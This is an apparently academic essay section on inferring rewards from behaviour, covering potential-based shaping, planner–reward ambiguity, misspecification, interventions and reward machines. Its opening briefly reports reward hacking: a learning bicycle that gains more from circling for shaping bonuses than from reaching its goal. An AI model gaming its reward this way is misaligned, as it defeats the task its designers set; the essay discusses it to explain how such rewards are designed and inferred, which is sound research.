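The clearest account of this obstacle comes from research on designing rewards. Designers often add bonuses for progress to help a program learn, and sometimes the program learns to collect the bonuses instead of doing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four places, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between places loses 1 point, and the move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, a move forward between places earns 2 points and a move back still loses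 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it scores highest by never reaching the goal. The same thing happened in a 1998 simulation, where the bicycle drove in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) presented a remedy, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It uses the recipe with $h$ from the first section. Each place has a number called its potential, and each move adds a bonus equal to the (discounted) potential of the new place minus that of the old one. If the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gains 3 points, but a move back loses 3. Going forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did without bonuses. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change the best behavior. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards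 by a positive number, may change the best behavior unless one knows more about the environment.

The same theorem is a problem for someone trying to infer a reward. Suppose the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 0, and the goal also has a potential of 0. The bicycle now gets bonuses for approaching the third place and loses the same total when it leaves.

| Move | Original reward | Reward with bonuses |
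|---|---|---|
| First place to second | −1 | 2 |
| Second to third | −1 | 2 |
| Third to fourth | −1 | −7 |
| Fourth to goal | 100 | 100 |
| Whole ride | 97 | 97 |

Under the rewards in the last column, the third place looks like a destination and a cut there would seem natural, but under the original rewards it is just a place along the way. The best ride is the same under both sets of rewards, so we cannot tell which is right by watching it.

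Building new roads would not help distinguish the two rewards. As with the town square in the first section, they imply different behavior only if the ride can end at the third place, without the loss for leaving. A rider with the bonuses would then gain 4 points by going to the third place and stopping, while a rider without them would lose 2. New surroundings are more informative if the reward can depend only on where the rider is, because a learner then has less freedom to offset a bonus for arriving with a loss for leaving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites two studies in which combining behavior from several tasks made the reward less ambiguous.

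### Separating planning from preferences

So far, we have assumed that we know how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns a reward into behavior, including habits and biases. For any behavior and any reward, there is some planner that connects the two. In particular, these three pairs always fit:

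- a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that looks only at the next action, with a reward of 1 for each action the person in fact takes and 0 for the others;
- a planner that tries to get the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards from the previous pair made negative.

The first two pairs are the most extreme ways to cut behavior. In one, everything the person does counts as a single habit, and in the other, every step counts as an end in itself.

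A preference for simplicity does not rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these pairs of planner and reward are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behavior, because a short program can build them from the behavior itself. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Observing the person in more environments does not solve the problem either, since the planner can be wrong in all of them.

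One objection is that this argument would also imply that we can't find the laws of physics by preferring simple theories, since "everything happens as it did" fits any history of the universe. And if a person's real planner and reward are the shortest description of their behavior, preferring simplicity would lead us to them. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that they are, since a reasonable description would have to specify, among other things, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. But they offer this only as a conjecture.

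I think the objection succeeds against the conjecture but not against the reversed signs, which do not depend on the conjecture. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because someone who wants to help a person has to know which part is the reward, while a physicist who only wants predictions does not need to care how a theory divides into parts.

Armstrong (2020) says in *Learning human preferences* that the result still lets us learn something about what people want, but only with some assumptions that behavior alone cannot supply. One of his examples, that people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen before, is an assumption about the unit of choice. In his optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of preferences and biases would let a program start learning from everything people have written about them. In his pessimistic scenario, the two are too entangled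 for a few examples to separate.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a practical workaround, which is to collect behavior on tasks with known rewards and learn from it how to infer rewards from behavior. The Wikipedia game could supply such data because it assigns each player a target. A learner could find out how players divide up a search, then use this to infer the goals of people browsing freely. This works only if people plan the same way when nobody has given them a target.

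### Small mistakes about the planner

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a learner whose assumptions are only roughly right can infer a reward far from the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. But a wrong value of the Boltzmann parameter $\alpha$ does not affect the ranking.

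Canceling bonuses help explain this. Suppose someone gets 950 points for reaching a café and loses 1,000 on leaving it a step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss counts as 950 when the person arrives, so the two cancel and don't affect where the person goes. A learner that uses 0.96 instead would value the visit at −10 and predict that the person avoids the café. It would therefore reject the true reward, and the mismatch grows with the size of the bonuses.

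These are worst cases, and few people have feelings about cafés that cancel out so exactly. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them.

Their theorems don't address mistakes about cuts, which can be much larger than the mistakes they do address. A learner that treats a cut as the end of the person's plan in effect sets the discount factor to zero at that point. A wrong unit of choice gives the learner the wrong list of alternatives, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that this can be catastrophic.

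### Predicting new behavior

The easiest test is to infer rewards from some of the recordings and see which way of cutting best predicts the rest. This guards against cuts that only fit chance patterns in the first set. It can decide between cuts that predict different actions, such as one that treats behavior as a fixed habit and one that treats it as a fresh choice every morning. But it cannot separate explanations that predict the same actions, such as rewards that differ only by bonuses that cancel out.

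Better prediction also doesn't show what a cut stands for. The predictions for the thirsty mice kept improving as intentions were added, up to six, but some of the cuts may have marked only when the water port was empty.

### Changing the environment

A new environment can separate explanations that predict the same behavior in the old one. The walker in the earlier example took the 6-step route through the square on all five days, instead of the direct 4-step route. A learner that allowed for habit put the odds that the walker likes the square at about 1.5 to 1. Suppose the walker's office moves, and the new trip from home also has a direct 4-step route and a 6-step route through the same square. The walker has no habit for this trip, so a single day of it is more informative than any number of days of the old one. If the walker goes through the square on the first day, the odds rise to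 about 11 to 1. If they take the direct route, the odds become about 5 to 1 against.

This assumes that the walker knows both new routes. People in an unfamiliar place may take a detour just to see where it leads. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work if the person improves in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

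An experimenter can also change how choices are presented. The bracketing experiments, for example, divided the same overall options into decisions in different ways.

### Removing a subgoal or opening a shortcut

One can test why someone keeps going to a place by changing something that matters under only one explanation. Suppose a person always walks home past a café, although another route is two steps shorter. They might like the café, be following a habit, or find the way home easier to work out from there. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

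| Reason for passing the café | The café closes but its street stays open | The person starts from somewhere new | The person gets directions for the shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the café | Takes the shorter route | Still goes by the café | Still goes by the café |
| Habit | Still goes by the café | Takes the shorter route | Still goes by the café, at least at first |
| Easier planning | Still goes by the café | Still goes by the café | Takes the shorter route |

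Each change separates one explanation from the other two, so telling all three apart takes two of the changes. Opening a new shortcut works much like giving directions, as long as the person notices the shortcut.

Closing the café does not show whether the person wanted to be there for its own sake, because they would also stop going if they only went to collect their house keys from a friend who works there. A better test would be to keep the café open and leave the keys with a neighbor. If the person still goes to the café, they probably have another reason to go.

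None of the studies of mice, cab drivers or robots described above removed a subgoal in this way. The experiment with rooms in several wings of a building came closest. People there mostly kept to the usual way even when another was better, though less often than when the usual way was best. So a test like this may show that someone is partly following a habit, rather than giving a clear yes or no.

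*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simpler problem, that an intervention can reveal what watching cannot. In its model, a user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user recognizes 80 percent of successes but also mistakes 10 percent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to the user to succeed 45 percent of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 45 percent of the time, so no amount of watching can tell them apart.

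Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, where the more a user believes in an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. The observer makes one option fail many times in a row and watches what the user picks next. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who already believed in it strongly enough will probably stick with it. With enough failures, the observer can tell the two users apart as reliably as desired.

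The same test is useless for a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, because that user reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. An intervention therefore helps only if the competing explanations predict different reactions to it. These results come from proofs and simulations about biased perception, but the reasoning also applies to dividing behavior into subgoals.

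### Asking the person

It is often quicker to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In the model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

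$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature of the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ matters, so $\theta_i = 4$ with $\beta_i = 0.5$ looks the same as $\theta_i = 2$ with full attention, $\beta_i = 1$.

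The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions led to significantly better estimates of the reward than random questions or collecting more demonstrations without questions.

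A robot using this method would probably not ask about the square, because the walker goes through it every day. In the robot's model, low variation is a sign that the person cares about something, but it can also come from habit or from having no other route. To decide between cuts, a learner would also need to ask about things that never vary. It could ask what the walker would do if the square were closed, or whether they had thought of the direct route.

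People can answer such questions wrongly. They may not have thought of the direct route until asked about it, and they may invent a reason for a habit. In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who keeps going through the square but would rather have gone directly may be acting out of habit. This comparison still requires an assumption about whether actions or approval better reflect what the person wants.

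### Keeping several cuts

If no test is available, a learner can keep several cuts and weight each by its probability. This does not show which one is right, but it can change what the learner should do. Suppose a navigation app is choosing a route for the walker. The detour is worth 2 points more than the direct route if the walker likes the square, and 2 points less otherwise. At odds of 1.5 to 1 that the walker likes it, the detour is better by about 0.4 points on average. Finding out for certain before choosing would add about another 0.8 points on average. The app should therefore ask if answering would lower the walker's score by less than 0.8 points, which is slightly less than the penalty for one extra step.

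A flat learner that puts the odds at 22,000 to 1 would expect to gain only about a ten-thousandth of a point by asking, so if it is confident in the wrong cut, it has almost no reason to check.

The average depends on which cuts the learner considers and on the prior probability of each. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid weights by keeping a set of rewards. They assume a limit on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of the best possible behavior, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and they prove that the set can close in on the right rewards even if nobody behaves optimally.

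The learner would have to combine the sets of rewards differently for cuts than for demonstrators. Every demonstrator's limit applies to the same true reward, so it makes sense to keep only the rewards that all of them allow. But usually at most one of the competing cuts is right, so a cautious learner should keep any reward that at least one plausible cut allows. That set may be too large to be of much use. Even the original method always leaves in a reward that is equal everywhere, which something else has to rule out.

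### Letting the state record progress

Another response is that we don't need to cut the behavior at all. If someone collects a parcel and then goes for a swim, their situation at the second stage includes already having the parcel, so one reward can cover the whole afternoon. The robots that kept a record of the subgoals they had reached worked this way.

Klassen's slides include an example from Ng and colleagues in which a program must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The program loses 1 point per step, and the state includes the flags collected so far. It heads for a different flag at each stage, but the rule for its reward stays the same throughout. Adding bonuses based on a potential that rises with each flag can help the program learn without changing the best route, so flags can earn bonuses even if they are only steps toward the goal.

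A reward machine is a general way to describe such tasks. It has a finite number of stages, including a starting stage. Each place has a label, such as "pickup" or "drop-off", and the current stage and the label of the next place determine the next stage and the reward. For a robot that carries goods back and forth, the machine can have one stage for going to the pickup point and another for going to the drop-off point. The reward for arriving at a place can then depend on what the robot has done before.

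Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the labels and the stages from behavior. Suppose two paths $\tau$ and $\tau'$ lead to the same place $s$, but the robot is more likely to take some action $a$ after one than after the other. The paths must then have led to different stages:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\tau)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; u(\tau)\neq u(\tau')$$

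Here $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $u(\tau)$ is the stage it has reached after path $\tau$. A program collects many such pairs of paths and searches for machines that satisfy all these conditions. Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to use paths no longer than the number of places times the square of the maximum number of stages. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a grid of 16 places, with four stages, the limit is 256 steps, but in practice paths of up to nine steps were enough.

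Checking every path still required about 414 million pairs. The active method instead looks for pairs on which about half of the remaining machines disagree, then asks how the robot would act after each path. It started with 1,152 machines that fitted all paths of up to six steps. By 13 steps, it had found the right machine in 96.6 percent of 30 trials, ignoring differences in the names of stages and labels. When the same number of questions were chosen at random, an average of 378 machines remained.

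The three places where cuts enter the likelihood fare differently under this approach.

| Assumption | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Reward span | One reward covers the whole task. The learner instead assumes a maximum number of stages, and that visible events cause every change of stage. |
| Recording boundary | The recording has to begin at the starting stage. |
| Unit of choice | The learner still assumes that people choose one step at a time. |

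A reward machine removes the need to guess when the reward changes only if the learner can see something that marks each new stage. When someone changes their mind halfway down a street, no label marks the change, so the reward machine can't account for why they turn around.

The active method also needs to know how the demonstrator would act after following any path it selects. This is easy to find out with a simulated robot, but someone would have to lead a person along each path and see what they do next, which is a way of changing the environment.

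Knowing the stages doesn't settle which of them the person values, because a stage can also have a potential, with a bonus for entering it and a matching loss for leaving. And habits can produce stages that have nothing to do with what the person wants. In the first section, a person turned left at a corner on the way to the station and right on the way home. If the route to the corner shows which routine the person is following, the method will assign the two routes to different stages. This will happen even if either turn would be just as quick for both destinations and the person chooses between them only out of habit.
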